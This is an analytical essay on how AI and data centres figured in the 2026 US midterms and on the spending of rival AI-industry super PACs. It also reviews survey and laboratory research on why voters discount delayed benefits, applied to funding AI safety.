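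Blue Rose has better evidence that a message about jobs can win votes. It tested more than 1,000 political videos in survey experiments and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its example is a video promising workers who lose their jobs to AI a new job, healthcare and protection from losing their homes, paid for by corporations and billionaires. So voters may be quite willing to reward politicians for acting on AI when the benefit is a secure income and somebody else pays. The video does not cover testing AI models or preventing a catastrophe.

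Distrust of technology companies could have turned voters against data centres even where bills and jobs were stable. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a growing "techlash" against billionaires with close ties to politicians and argues that data centres have become a proxy for larger debates about the economy. Blue Rose found that 56% of Americans distrusted government and industry leaders who say AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone, while 36% trusted them. This distrust makes people want rules for companies, but it may also make them doubt that a government close to those companies would spend a safety tax well.

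The biggest rival explanation is that people were voting against President Trump and would have done so even without data centres. CBS News called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration policies had gone too far and military action against Iran had been a mistake. The swing to the Democrats was also broad. According to KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026), their margin improved on 2024 by 34 points among voters under 30, 21 points among Latinos, 16 points among men and 13 points among women.

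The voters who moved away from Republicans weren't always the ones who most disliked data centres. The Standard reports that Republican support fell sharply among people without college degrees, but in Emerson's July poll only 37% of people with a high school degree opposed data centres, compared with 79% of those with postgraduate degrees. The parties were also effectively tied on the issue in the Times/Siena poll, where 42% trusted Republicans more to handle data centres and 40% trusted Democrats more.

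The Conversation's article argues that data centres helped the Democrats. Opponents of data centres favoured the local Democratic House candidate over the Republican by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. This is the best evidence that data centres affected votes for candidates, but the causation could run the other way. Trump strongly defended data centres before the election, so people who had turned against him over prices or the war might have turned against data centres too. The controls don't rule this out, because two people with the same party and ideology can still have very different opinions of the president.

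Opposition to data centres often didn't change votes. Most Republicans in the exit poll didn't want a data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The issue evidently had low salience for them, meaning it mattered less than party loyalty or other policies.

Ohio is the most likely exception. The Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted after running advertisements that called him "the face of data centers in Ohio". Truthout quotes an internal memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee that described data centres as a bigger burden on Husted than anything else in the race. According to CBS News (2026), opponents of data centres voted for Brown, but so did people who thought the economy was bad. Many voters surely belonged to both groups.

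A comparison between districts would be more convincing. In June, *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026) counted more than 200 data centres going up in dozens of competitive House districts. If Democrats gained more in those districts than in otherwise similar ones, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much data centres helped them. Without that comparison, the safest conclusion is that AI added something to a swing that would mostly have happened anyway.

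### Two networks with money from the AI industry

The campaign also tested Olson's prediction that a few firms will organise more easily than a large public. Both sides in the dispute over AI rules used super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, then created Public First to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

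The figures below come mainly from a post-election report by NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

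Leading the Future fits Olson's prediction well. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts its funding at $125 million. According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm with large AI investments, gave $25 million each. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave another $25 million. These three people therefore supplied about 60% of the money, and each had enough at stake to make a large donation worthwhile whether or not other investors gave.

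But groups that wanted stronger safeguards outspent the industry. Filings up to 20 October show that Leading the Future spent about $34 million on federal candidates, while those groups spent about $39 million, according to CNBC's count, reported by UA.News. Neither side spent an especially large amount by American standards. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million.

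### What the win rates hide

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85% of their races, compared with 59% for Public First. This gap doesn't show that money against regulation was more effective, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. For example, a group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 40% chance could expect to win about 41 of the 48 races, or 85%, even if its money changed no votes.

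The groups may gain some goodwill in Congress by donating to candidates who are certain to win, and doing so makes the groups look powerful. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy and looks instead at the competitive races. By the morning after the election, candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of these twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

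Those figures show little about AI money alone, however, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, and some of the rest came from AI groups that disagree with one another about regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, looked only at AI super PACs and found just 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. With so little money in those races, almost any pattern of wins and losses would be weak evidence of its effect.

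The national swing also affected both networks. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either one lost, Stan reports. In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost the Senate race to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have hurt her, but Republicans also lost Senate seats in Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups had spent much less.

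Voters also weren't always choosing between positions on AI. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and didn't mention AI directly. *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (Associated Press, 2026) describes how AI and cryptocurrency groups promised to fight Trump in the state's Democratic primaries in March. Strategists who expected voters to like the industry's position would presumably have talked about it more. Winning a race with an advertisement about Trump doesn't show that voters wanted fewer AI rules.

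### Bores, Wiener and Rutinel

The most expensive fight took place in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores ran in the Democratic primary in June. As a state legislator, Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Micah Lasher beat him 39% to 35%.

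Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's loss doesn't show that voters rejected it. It's also unclear whether the attacks caused his defeat. Bores was far from the frontrunner when Leading the Future first attacked him in November 2025, and the attention helped his campaign, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). Without the attacks and the $15 million that came in response, he might have finished much further behind.

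The contest may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped his plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic funder, later said he wouldn't donate again. Olson argued that small groups are easier to organise, but relying on a handful of donors also makes a group fragile, because losing even one costs it a lot of money.

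Two other politicians who had written state AI laws won House seats. Scott Wiener wrote California's law as a state senator, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's law, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans in a competitive district. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, and a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary.

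These wins show that writing an AI law needn't end a political career, even when the industry has millions of dollars to spend against its critics, but not that writing one helps a candidate win. Rutinel was a Democrat running against a Republican in a year when Democrats gained almost everywhere, and he might well have won without his AI record. A fairer test would compare him with Democrats in similar districts who had no such record.

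### Who paid for the public's side

The general public didn't pay for most of Public First's spending. Scripps News reports that Public First Action, the network's advocacy group, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave $1 million. This is compatible with Olson's theory, which allows for one member of a group caring enough about a shared benefit to pay a large part of the cost alone.

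Anthropic's donations are consistent with several motives that are hard to separate. Its leaders say they are worried about dangerous AI. The company also already spends heavily on safety, and binding rules would make its rivals bear similar costs, which is the logic of the shared safety tax applied to companies. The rules may also give Anthropic a commercial advantage, particularly if smaller competitors find them harder to follow.

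It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's money reached the campaigns. Sledge reports that the company gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections, but the Associated Press describes Public First's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, as funded by Anthropic. The condition may make little practical difference, because if one donor pays for a network's lobbying and staff, other donors' money can go to advertisements.

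Public First represented only some of the people who wanted tougher rules. In Illinois, the Associated Press found that both networks opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy regulation of technology and higher taxes on the rich. One of Public First's biggest beneficiaries, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, narrowly survived a primary challenge from a progressive. Much of the contest was therefore between two parts of the AI industry that disagreed about how strictly the government should regulate it. Groups closer to Olson's unorganised public, such as Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent far less.

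Winning elections doesn't guarantee either network the laws it wants. Leading the Future's allies spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. But Leading the Future mostly needs to prevent legislation, which is easier than passing it. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one even if most voters support it.

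## The Social Security experiment: why voters mark down benefits that come later

None of the AI polls gave a date for the benefits of safety rules, so they couldn't show whether delay weakens support. Alan Jacobs, who studies long-term "policy investments", and Scott Matthews tested this in 2008 with a proposed reform of Social Security, the American public pension programme. They presented early results in *Does Timing Matter?* (2008) and the finished study in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012).

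### A $300 sacrifice to soften a later crisis

The survey company Knowledge Networks questioned 1,067 American adults in February 2008 and ran a second wave that summer. It had recruited its panel by dialling random phone numbers and gave free internet access to households that had none, so the sample should resemble the population better than an opt-in panel.

All respondents read a short brief, a few sentences at a time. They read that the number of pensioners was growing faster than the number of workers, so at some point workers would have to pay more tax and pensioners would receive less. The brief described one possible reform, which would immediately raise the average worker's payroll tax by $300 a year, cut the typical pension by the same amount, and save the money until the crisis came. Respondents also read that many workers and pensioners were already short of money and that the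 plan would make it harder for them to get by.

Jacobs and Matthews randomly varied three things. The crisis was 5, 10 or 40 years away. Some respondents read that experts thought the plan would be easy to carry out, that similar reforms had worked smoothly, and that the plan was "a simple matter of bookkeeping", while others read nothing about its chances of success. The losses the reform would prevent were "much larger" than the $300, exactly $600 a year, or a sum that depended on the delay.

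Respondents then said whether they supported the plan, whether they were willing to pay its costs, and whether it was a good idea. On each question, only 40% to 44% answered favourably. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (strongest opposition) to 1 (strongest support). When the size of the benefit didn't depend on the delay, average support in the first wave was 0.449 for a crisis 5 years away, 0.396 for 10 years and 0.349 for 40 years. The drop from 5 to 40 years is statistically significant, but the drop from 10 to 40 could be due to chance.

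Support in the first wave was therefore about 29% higher when the benefit was near. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013), a summary of the finished study, reports a difference of nearly 20%, so the second wave probably showed a smaller effect. Neither difference is enormous; the one in the first wave was about as large as the difference associated with having a college degree.

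Many respondents didn't fully believe the date they had read. Among those told that the crisis was 40 years away, the median guess afterwards was 20 years, compared with 6 years among those told 5. The median guesses therefore differed by only 14 years, while the dates in the brief differed by 35, and support might have fallen further if people had believed the later date.

The later date also made the reform a worse deal. Workers would give up $300 a year until the crisis, so each would pay $1,500 if the crisis came in 5 years but $12,000 if it came in 40, to avoid the same yearly loss. Jacobs and Matthews calculate that the real return on the sacrifice fell from about 15% a year to about 2%. Even a perfectly patient person who trusted the government completely could prefer the 5-year version.

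To test this explanation, the researchers offered some respondents a benefit that grew with the delay: $350 a year for a crisis in 5 years, $400 for one in 10, and $950 for one in 40. This kept the return at 2.9% if the cost and the benefit are treated as single payments. The change made no statistically significant difference, and the researchers concluded that respondents had ignored the rate of return. That conclusion is too strong for the first wave, where the estimated gap between the 5-year and 40-year versions shrank by roughly half and the sample was too small to show whether this happened by chance.

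### Separating impatience from doubt

People may prefer early benefits because they are impatient, hardly think about the distant future, or doubt that a distant benefit will come. Lack of attention can't be the whole explanation here, because respondents read about the benefits several times and a summary stayed on the screen while they answered.

To separate impatience from doubt, the researchers looked for people who had little reason to doubt the reform. If impatience causes the effect, these people should still mark down a benefit 40 years away. If doubt causes it, they should care much less about the date.

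The reassurance was meant to create such people, but in the first wave it barely worked. About 46% of those who read it thought the reform was likely to solve the problem, compared with 40% of those who didn't read it, and the reassurance did not significantly change the effect of timing. In their account of the finished study, however, Jacobs and Matthews report that it made the effect of timing significantly smaller.

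The survey also measured trust in government by asking whether people in government waste a lot of tax money, some of it or not very much. Among first-wave respondents who answered "a lot" and hadn't read the reassurance, willingness to pay was about 18 points higher on a 100-point scale when the crisis was 5 years away than when it was 40. Among those who thought the government wasted less, the date made no detectable difference. This is also evidence against the idea that people were rejecting a worse bargain, because delay reduced the return just as much for those who trusted the government.

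This comparison used only 193 people, though, and Jacobs and Matthews made it after trying other measures of trust and support that gave weaker results or none. Researchers who try enough combinations will sometimes find a large difference by chance. Jacobs and Matthews reached the same conclusion after adding the second wave, which makes chance a less likely explanation. It doesn't rule chance out, because the combined data include the first wave.

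The experiment also didn't assign people their level of trust at random, so those who trust the government may differ in other ways. For example, they might read a government plan less carefully and miss the date. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* checks for this in its footnotes and finds that trust had no significant effect on how long people spent reading or on when they thought the crisis would come.

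The researchers also looked for impatience more directly, using age and other characteristics that earlier studies had linked to it, and found little sign that it explained the effect of timing. But these characteristics are only rough substitutes for measuring patience, so the study could have missed a modest effect of impatience. The researchers also found little evidence that people wanted to pay later because they expected to be richer by then.

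Jacobs and Matthews distinguish between doubt that a policy will work and doubt that politicians will keep their promise. A pension reform depends on forecasts of births, deaths and economic growth, which are more likely to be wrong over 40 years than over 5. Politicians might also spend money collected for Social Security on fighter jets, and a longer wait gives more governments the chance to do so. Evidence that the plan works can address the first doubt, but voters with the second need something that stops politicians from taking the money.

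### Who handles the money

If people doubt politicians' promises, they should be more willing to pay when an institution they trust is in charge. *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) describes three online experiments that tested this on representative samples of American adults. In one, participants considered a proposal to raise the petrol tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than when Congress would. The researchers attribute the difference to people's confidence that each institution would keep its promise.

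Conservatives responded most strongly. Putting local governments in charge instead of Congress doubled their support for the tax. Many conservatives who oppose such taxes may therefore want better roads but not trust Congress to provide them.

The other two experiments tested budget rules. People were more willing to pay for public investments, from environmental protection to border control, when the money would go into a trust fund, an account reserved for a single purpose. But giving the decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them. In their full article on these experiments, *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), Jacobs and Matthews attribute the public's uncertainty to two problems. Officials may pursue their own aims instead of the public's, and a government that sincerely makes a promise may later have good reason to break it. A trust fund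 reduces the second problem. Unelected officials have less need to divert money before an election, but voters can't remove them either, which may be why they inspire so little confidence.

These later experiments provide better evidence about trust than the Social Security study because the researchers assigned the institutions and rules at random. The experiments show that doubt about promises makes people less willing to pay for public investment. But the researchers didn't vary the date of the benefit, so the results don't show whether this doubt grows with the delay.

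### Finland and Britain

Finnish voters seem more patient, and trust in politics doesn't seem to explain why. In February 2019, Christensen and Rapeli ran a conjoint experiment with 830 adults who were broadly representative of the Finnish electorate. Each person chose seven times between two policy proposals, whose benefits would arrive within 2 years, in 5 to 10 years, or in 20 to 30 years. The proposals also varied in subject, cost, size of benefit, chance of success, which level of government would decide, and whether politicians and experts supported them.

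People chose proposals that would bring benefits in 5 to 10 years about as often as those that would bring them within 2. A wait of 20 to 30 years made a proposal 3.7 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while a large tax increase made it 19 points less likely. People who trusted parliament, politicians and political parties reacted to delay in much the same way as people who didn't. But only 87 respondents had high trust, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

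The design of the Finnish experiment may partly explain why its results seem to contradict the American ones. Christensen and Rapeli told respondents how likely each proposal was to succeed. If a long wait usually bothers people because it makes success less likely, stating the odds should remove much of the effect of delay, and trust should then make less difference. The doubt explanation would therefore predict a small penalty for delay, provided that people believed the stated odds.

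The two studies also measured different kinds of trust. In the first wave of the Social Security study, a standard set of three questions about trust in government didn't explain who disliked delay either. Only the question about wasted tax money showed any sign of doing so, whereas Christensen and Rapeli asked about political institutions in general.

Whether people have to pay may matter too. Every American respondent read about a $300 sacrifice, whereas many of the Finnish proposals involved no tax increase. In Finland, a small tax increase had almost no effect on a proposal's popularity if the benefit came soon, but lowered it by about seven points if the benefit was 20 to 30 years away. Jacobs and Matthews likewise found that the date mattered more when they asked whether people were willing to pay than when they combined all three questions. People may think harder about when they will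 benefit when they know they have to pay.

*Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) tested whether people prefer early benefits because they want to be alive to see them. Barnfield asked 2,405 people in the United Kingdom to choose between policies that would save British lives. Some read how many years the benefits would take to arrive, while others read whether the benefits would arrive within their own lifetime, shortly after it or long after it.

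People preferred benefits within their lifetime to benefits shortly after it by about 8 percentage points, and to benefits long after it by 14. But support didn't fall especially sharply once respondents could expect to be dead. Those aged 55 and over preferred a 65-year wait to a 100-year wait by 8 points, nearly as much as they preferred a 10-year wait to a 30-year one. Parents and people without children gave similar answers. The number of lives saved mattered more than the date, and most people would rather save 100,000 lives in the distant future than 500 within their own lifetime.

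| | United States | Finland | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Smaller tax rises and pension cuts later | Better living conditions | Lives saved |
| Delays compared | 5, 10 and 40 years | 0–2, 5–10 and 20–30 years | 10 to 100 years |
| Were the odds of success stated? | Only in the reassurance | Yes | No |
| Effect of delay | Support fell by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Up to 3.7 points less likely to be chosen | Up to 32 points less likely to be chosen (ages 55 and over) |

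Delay had a much larger effect in the United Kingdom than in Finland, which would be expected if people assume distant benefits are unlikely unless told the odds. But the British delays were also much longer, and British respondents had fewer other features to consider, so doubt may explain only part of the difference.

Barnfield concludes that selfishness doesn't drive the preference for early benefits and suggests that doubt is the main reason for it. The first claim is well supported, but he didn't measure doubt. A person could be certain that a policy will work and expect no personal gain from it, yet still care less about lives saved in a century than about lives saved in ten years. Asking people whether they expect to benefit personally can't detect this kind of impatience on society's behalf.

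### Measuring patience without measuring fear of risk

A better test would measure each person's patience and see whether it predicts the policies they support. The usual method is to offer a choice between some money today and more money later. Someone who takes the money today may be impatient, but she may also worry that the later payment will never arrive. Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, tried to separate these motives with a technique called convex time budgets. People make 24 decisions about how to divide money between an earlier and a later date. For example, they might be able to take $19 sooner, $20 later or one of four mixtures. The model assumes that someone who receives x today and y after k days values the combination as

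x^α + βδ^k y^α

δ measures patience. The lower it is, the more each extra day of waiting reduces the value of the later payment. β captures any special preference for being paid today, and α measures attitudes to risk. Lengthening the wait shows how much people mind delay. Changing the reward for the same wait shows how willing they are to put all their money on one date. Someone who dislikes risk tends to split the money between dates.

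The researchers tried the method on 5,820 American adults and found that patience didn't predict support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, removing carbon from the air, reducing public debt or investing in education. In a separate survey of 4,075 people, patience did predict a simpler choice between two ways to pay for local water pipe repairs. More patient people were about 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose equal payments over payments that started low and rose.

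Respondents read that engineers had approved both repair plans and that either would solve the problem. Patience therefore predicted people's choices when they had little reason to doubt the result, but not when they judged much less certain policies. This fits the idea that doubt outweighs impatience in real policy debates. It's also possible that the measure of patience was too narrow, since someone's willingness to wait a few weeks for about $20 may reveal little about how she values benefits in 2060.

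Bechtel and colleagues also asked people directly how willing they were to give up something today to benefit more in the future. Those who said they were willing supported all the long-term policies more strongly, but they were also more likely to support paid maternity leave, which has little to do with patience. Some people may give whichever answers make them look good. Surveys that ask people how patient they are may therefore exaggerate the importance of patience.

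### Making people think about their children

In *Valuing the Future*, Gazmararian (2024) studied what happens when a person's time horizon changes. He used a survey of the same 9,500 American adults in 2010, 2012 and 2014. During that time, 187 of them became parents, and their support for immediate action on climate change rose by 4.3 percentage points compared with similar people who remained childless. The effect seemed to weaken after two to four years.

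Having a child changes far more than a person's view of the future, so he also ran two experiments. In the first, half of 2,006 adults read a message asking them to think about their children, or to imagine having some. The message made them 0.17 standard deviations more willing to sacrifice for the next generation, and also more willing to pay higher taxes to combat climate change. In the second, some of the 1,269 parents wrote about their hopes for their children. This lengthened their stated time horizons by 0.11 standard deviations and seemed to raise their support for climate policy by less than in the first experiment.

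This is evidence that concern for the future affects support for long-term policies, but it is weaker than it looks. Gazmararian measured time horizons with questions very similar to the one that predicted support for maternity leave. In the first experiment, the questions about time horizons and taxes both mentioned making the next generation better off, so someone who had just been thinking about children could easily answer both the same way. Thinking about children may also make people feel more responsible in general.

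His results are compatible with those of Jacobs and Matthews because the two studies asked different questions. Making people care more about the future may raise support for a policy even if they dislike delay for some reason other than impatience. For example, a parent may want the government to protect her son in 2060 but doubt that it will.

### What would raise support for delayed benefits

If doubt is the main obstacle, changing who controls the money should raise support more than asking people to care about their grandchildren. A rough comparison supports this. Support for the petrol tax was a third higher under the more trusted institutions. Becoming a parent, which surely affects people more than any advertisement could, raised support for climate action by roughly 8% (4.3 points, in a sample where about 54% already supported it). The policies and questions were very different,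 so the gap between these figures may not be accurate.

Early, visible results should also help, because a voter who has seen part of a programme work has less reason to doubt the rest. None of these experiments tested this directly by showing people the results of a programme's first stage. People in the Finnish research accepted a wait of 5 to 10 years, which suggests that a government may have longer than one term to produce early results. Jacobs and Matthews also recommend simple plans, because voters are more likely to believe in a plan they can understand.

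None of this research was about AI, so applying it to AI safety is an inference. The research suggests that more people would vote for an AI safety tax if the money went into a dedicated fund and a body they trusted published regular reports on which models it had tested and which dangerous flaws developers had fixed before release. A new agency of independent experts might reassure voters less than its designers expect, because unelected officials made little difference in the American experiments.

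Voters would still be harder to persuade on AI safety than on pension reform. Respondents in the Social Security study read that a crisis was coming in a particular year and that a known sum of money would soften it. With AI, both the danger and the remedy are less certain. A trust fund could reassure voters that the money will go to safety research, but not that the research will succeed or that there was a catastrophe to prevent. If the programme worked perfectly, there would be no catastrophe, which is also what voters who never believed in the danger would expect.

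## Laboratory games in which a group pays now to prevent a later loss

Respondents in the Social Security study only had to say whether they would give up $300. In laboratory games, people give up real money, and what they get in return depends on what the other players do. The games can therefore show whether people keep paying when they could free-ride, and whether they stop when they expect others not to pay.

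### Six players and a €120 target

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed the best-known of these games in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, and then saw what the others had paid. They did not get these payments back. The group had to collect €120 by the end, an average of €20 each. Players kept the rest of their money if the group reached this target, but otherwise lost it with a probability they had known from the start.

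| Chance of losing savings if the group falls short | Groups that reached €120 | Average earnings if everyone pays €20 | Average earnings if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

Only the version with a 90% risk of loss tests whether people can cooperate when doing so clearly leaves them better off. At a 50% risk, a group did equally well on average by paying half its money or none of it, and at 10%, paying left it worse off on average. The ten failures at 10% are therefore not evidence that people ignore a one-in-ten risk. Those groups paid in €73 on average, although a selfish group would have paid nothing.

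The failures at 90% are harder to understand. The five groups that missed the target collected €112.80 on average, so another €1.20 per member would have reached it. Each member had about €21 left and a 90% chance of losing it.

In the last round, a player does better on average to keep her money if she is sure the others will pay too little for the group to reach €120, even with her help. Suppose the group has €110 and she has €22 left. If the other five pay €6 between them, she can complete the €120 by paying €4, the maximum, and go home with €18. If they pay only €4 between them, the group ends up with €118 even if she pays the maximum. She then has a one-in-ten chance of keeping €18, worth €1.80 on average. If she had paid nothing, she would have had the same chance of keeping €22, worth €2.20.

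But she doesn't need much faith in the other players to keep paying. If they can't reach the target without her and the risk of loss is 90%, paying is the better bet when there is more than about a 2.5% chance that her €4 will complete it, because she would probably lose the money anyway. With a 50% risk, she needs a 22% chance. With a 10% risk, she does better to keep her €4 even if it would certainly save the group. So doubts about other players discourage paying most when the risk is moderate. At 90%, a selfish player would nearly always pay, and the groups that narrowly failed probably included people who refused to pay more than their share to make up for others.

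Milinski and colleagues suggest convincing people that they will very probably suffer a large loss if they invest too little. The survey Jones cites doesn't support that claim about AI, since the median researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%. But a much smaller risk can justify Jones's modest safety budget, because it would take a third of 1% of GDP, whereas the players in the game had to give up half their money.

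### Money tomorrow, in seven weeks, or as oak trees

In 2013, Jennifer Jacquet, Milinski and colleagues added delayed rewards to the game. *Honour, Shame and Climate Change*, by their co-author Hauert (2015), describes the rules. Six players again had €40 each and together needed to contribute €120, but this time they kept whatever they hadn't paid in, even if the group failed. Each player could also earn a €45 bonus, which the group had a 90% chance of losing if it missed the target. Some groups would receive the bonus the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees.

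The average payments in the table come from the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013).

| What a successful group received | Groups that reached €120 | Average amount collected |
|---|---|---|
| €45 each, the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| €45 each, seven weeks later | 4 of 11 | €83 |
| Oak trees worth €45 per player | 0 of 11 | €57 |

Comparing the two cash versions isolates the effect of delay, because players receive the same money in both and only the date changes. Success fell from 70% to 36% with the later date, but with 21 groups the drop could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Ordinary discounting can't explain it. At 7% a year, a seven-week wait makes €45 worth about 40 cents less, and a group that paid its €120 still earned €65 a head, compared with an average of €44.50 if nobody paid. If the wait did put people off, they may have doubted that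 the money would come, or expected the other players to lose interest.

The failure of the tree groups was almost certainly not due to chance (p = 0.0005, compared with all the cash groups), but it has several possible causes. The benefit would take decades to arrive and would go mostly to strangers. The Long Now Foundation notes that it also took a different form from the cash. Some players may not care for oak trees. A version that gave €45 per player to a charity the next day would help show how much of the failure was due to delay and how much to the benefit going to other people.

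In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (2021), Chang, Kristensen and colleagues gave players a shared resource that they could use up or leave to a later group. Some players had a 50% chance of being in that later group themselves. This chance made them leave more, except when they also heard a recording of people chatting. The researchers suspect that the chatter made the group seem larger and a personal benefit less likely.

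The tree groups weren't completely selfish. A player who cared only about her own money would have paid nothing, but players paid nearly €10 each on average. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) reports that one group reached €116. It adds that the players were anonymous and couldn't reward or punish one another, so groups in ordinary life might cooperate more.

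An earlier game by the same researchers supports her. Six students from the same class had $12 each and could pay $1 into a common pool in each of 12 rounds. The researchers doubled the pool and shared it equally, so a player got back 33 cents of every dollar she paid. Contributions rose by about 50% when students knew that the two most generous players would have to show themselves after round ten, and by a similar amount when they knew that the two least generous would. Esteem rewards people immediately for a sacrifice that otherwise mostly benefits others. Voters can't earn it by supporting a safety tax in a secret ballot, but a company that lets in outside evaluators might earn some.

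### A pool that one group can empty

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) ran a game in which players gained nothing personally by cooperating. Each generation of five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next generation if the five took no more than 50 units in total; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance that another would follow. A player earned most by taking 20, whatever the others did.

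When people made their own choices, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only four of the 18 pools were still full when they passed to a second generation. Two lasted until the third generation and none until the fourth. In most of the groups that emptied a pool, only a minority had taken more than their share.

Hauser and colleagues then let groups vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and everybody received the median proposal. All 20 pools lasted until the end of the game.

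A rough calculation shows that much of this came from restraining the minority. Suppose each player has a 68% chance of being a cooperator and one greedy player is enough to empty the pool. Without a vote, the pool survives a generation only when all five players cooperate, which happens about 15% of the time. Under a median vote, three cooperators are enough, so the same players would save the pool about 81% of the time.

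That wouldn't have saved every pool, because with an 81% chance of surviving each generation, only about a third would survive five. But voting also raised the share of cooperators from 68% to 88%, which lifts a pool's chance of surviving one generation to nearly 99% and five generations to 93%.

Hauser and colleagues attribute this rise to conditional cooperation. In the version without a vote, a player who takes only 10 units may hold back for nothing because somebody else takes 20. In the vote, nobody in her generation can take more than she does, and she needs only two others to side with her instead of four.

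Some of the extra cooperators may instead have voted for 10 units because they could feel generous while giving up little. A player who chooses alone always gives up 10 units by taking 10 instead of 20. A player who votes for 10 gives up those units only if her vote decides the result, which happens when the other four split evenly. With 68% cooperators, that is about 28% of the time, so she gives up less than three units on average. The experiment can't separate this motive from the previous explanation, but the distinction may not matter much for a safety tax, since one vote is even less likely to decide a real ballot.

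The vote worked only when it bound everyone. In another version, three of the five players had to follow their own median vote, while the other two chose freely how much to take. Seven in ten pools survived the first generation, but over the whole game only 32% of generations started with a full pool and left enough for it to refill. When Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games from the players' choices, 1.5% of pools were still full after 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that committed only some countries to cutting emissions. An AI slowdown that left out one leading country would have the same weakness.

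Peer punishment works less well than a binding vote. In Lohse and Waichman (2020), *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, groups playing a laboratory version of the game rarely provided for their successors when players could not punish each other. Letting players punish others in their own generation helped only partly.

In the voting game, when Hauser and colleagues cut the chance that another generation would exist from 80% to 60%, 89% of generations still left enough for the pool to refill. The figure was lower, at 71%, when players had to limit themselves to 6 units each instead of 10 for the pool to refill. People seem fairly willing to make a sacrifice for successors who may never exist, provided that the rules are clear and everyone else makes it too.

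### When nobody knows the target

Milinski's players knew that €120 would be enough to prevent the loss, but few real dangers have a known threshold like this. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) point out that climate negotiators agreed on a limit of 2°C in Copenhagen and said a year later that it might have to be 1.5°C.

Suppose ten players will each lose €15 unless the group buys enough €1 tokens. If the target is 150 tokens and they have 149, whoever buys the last one saves herself €15. If the target is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more token reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €1.50 to the group but 15 cents to the buyer, so no player has a selfish reason to spend €1 on it.

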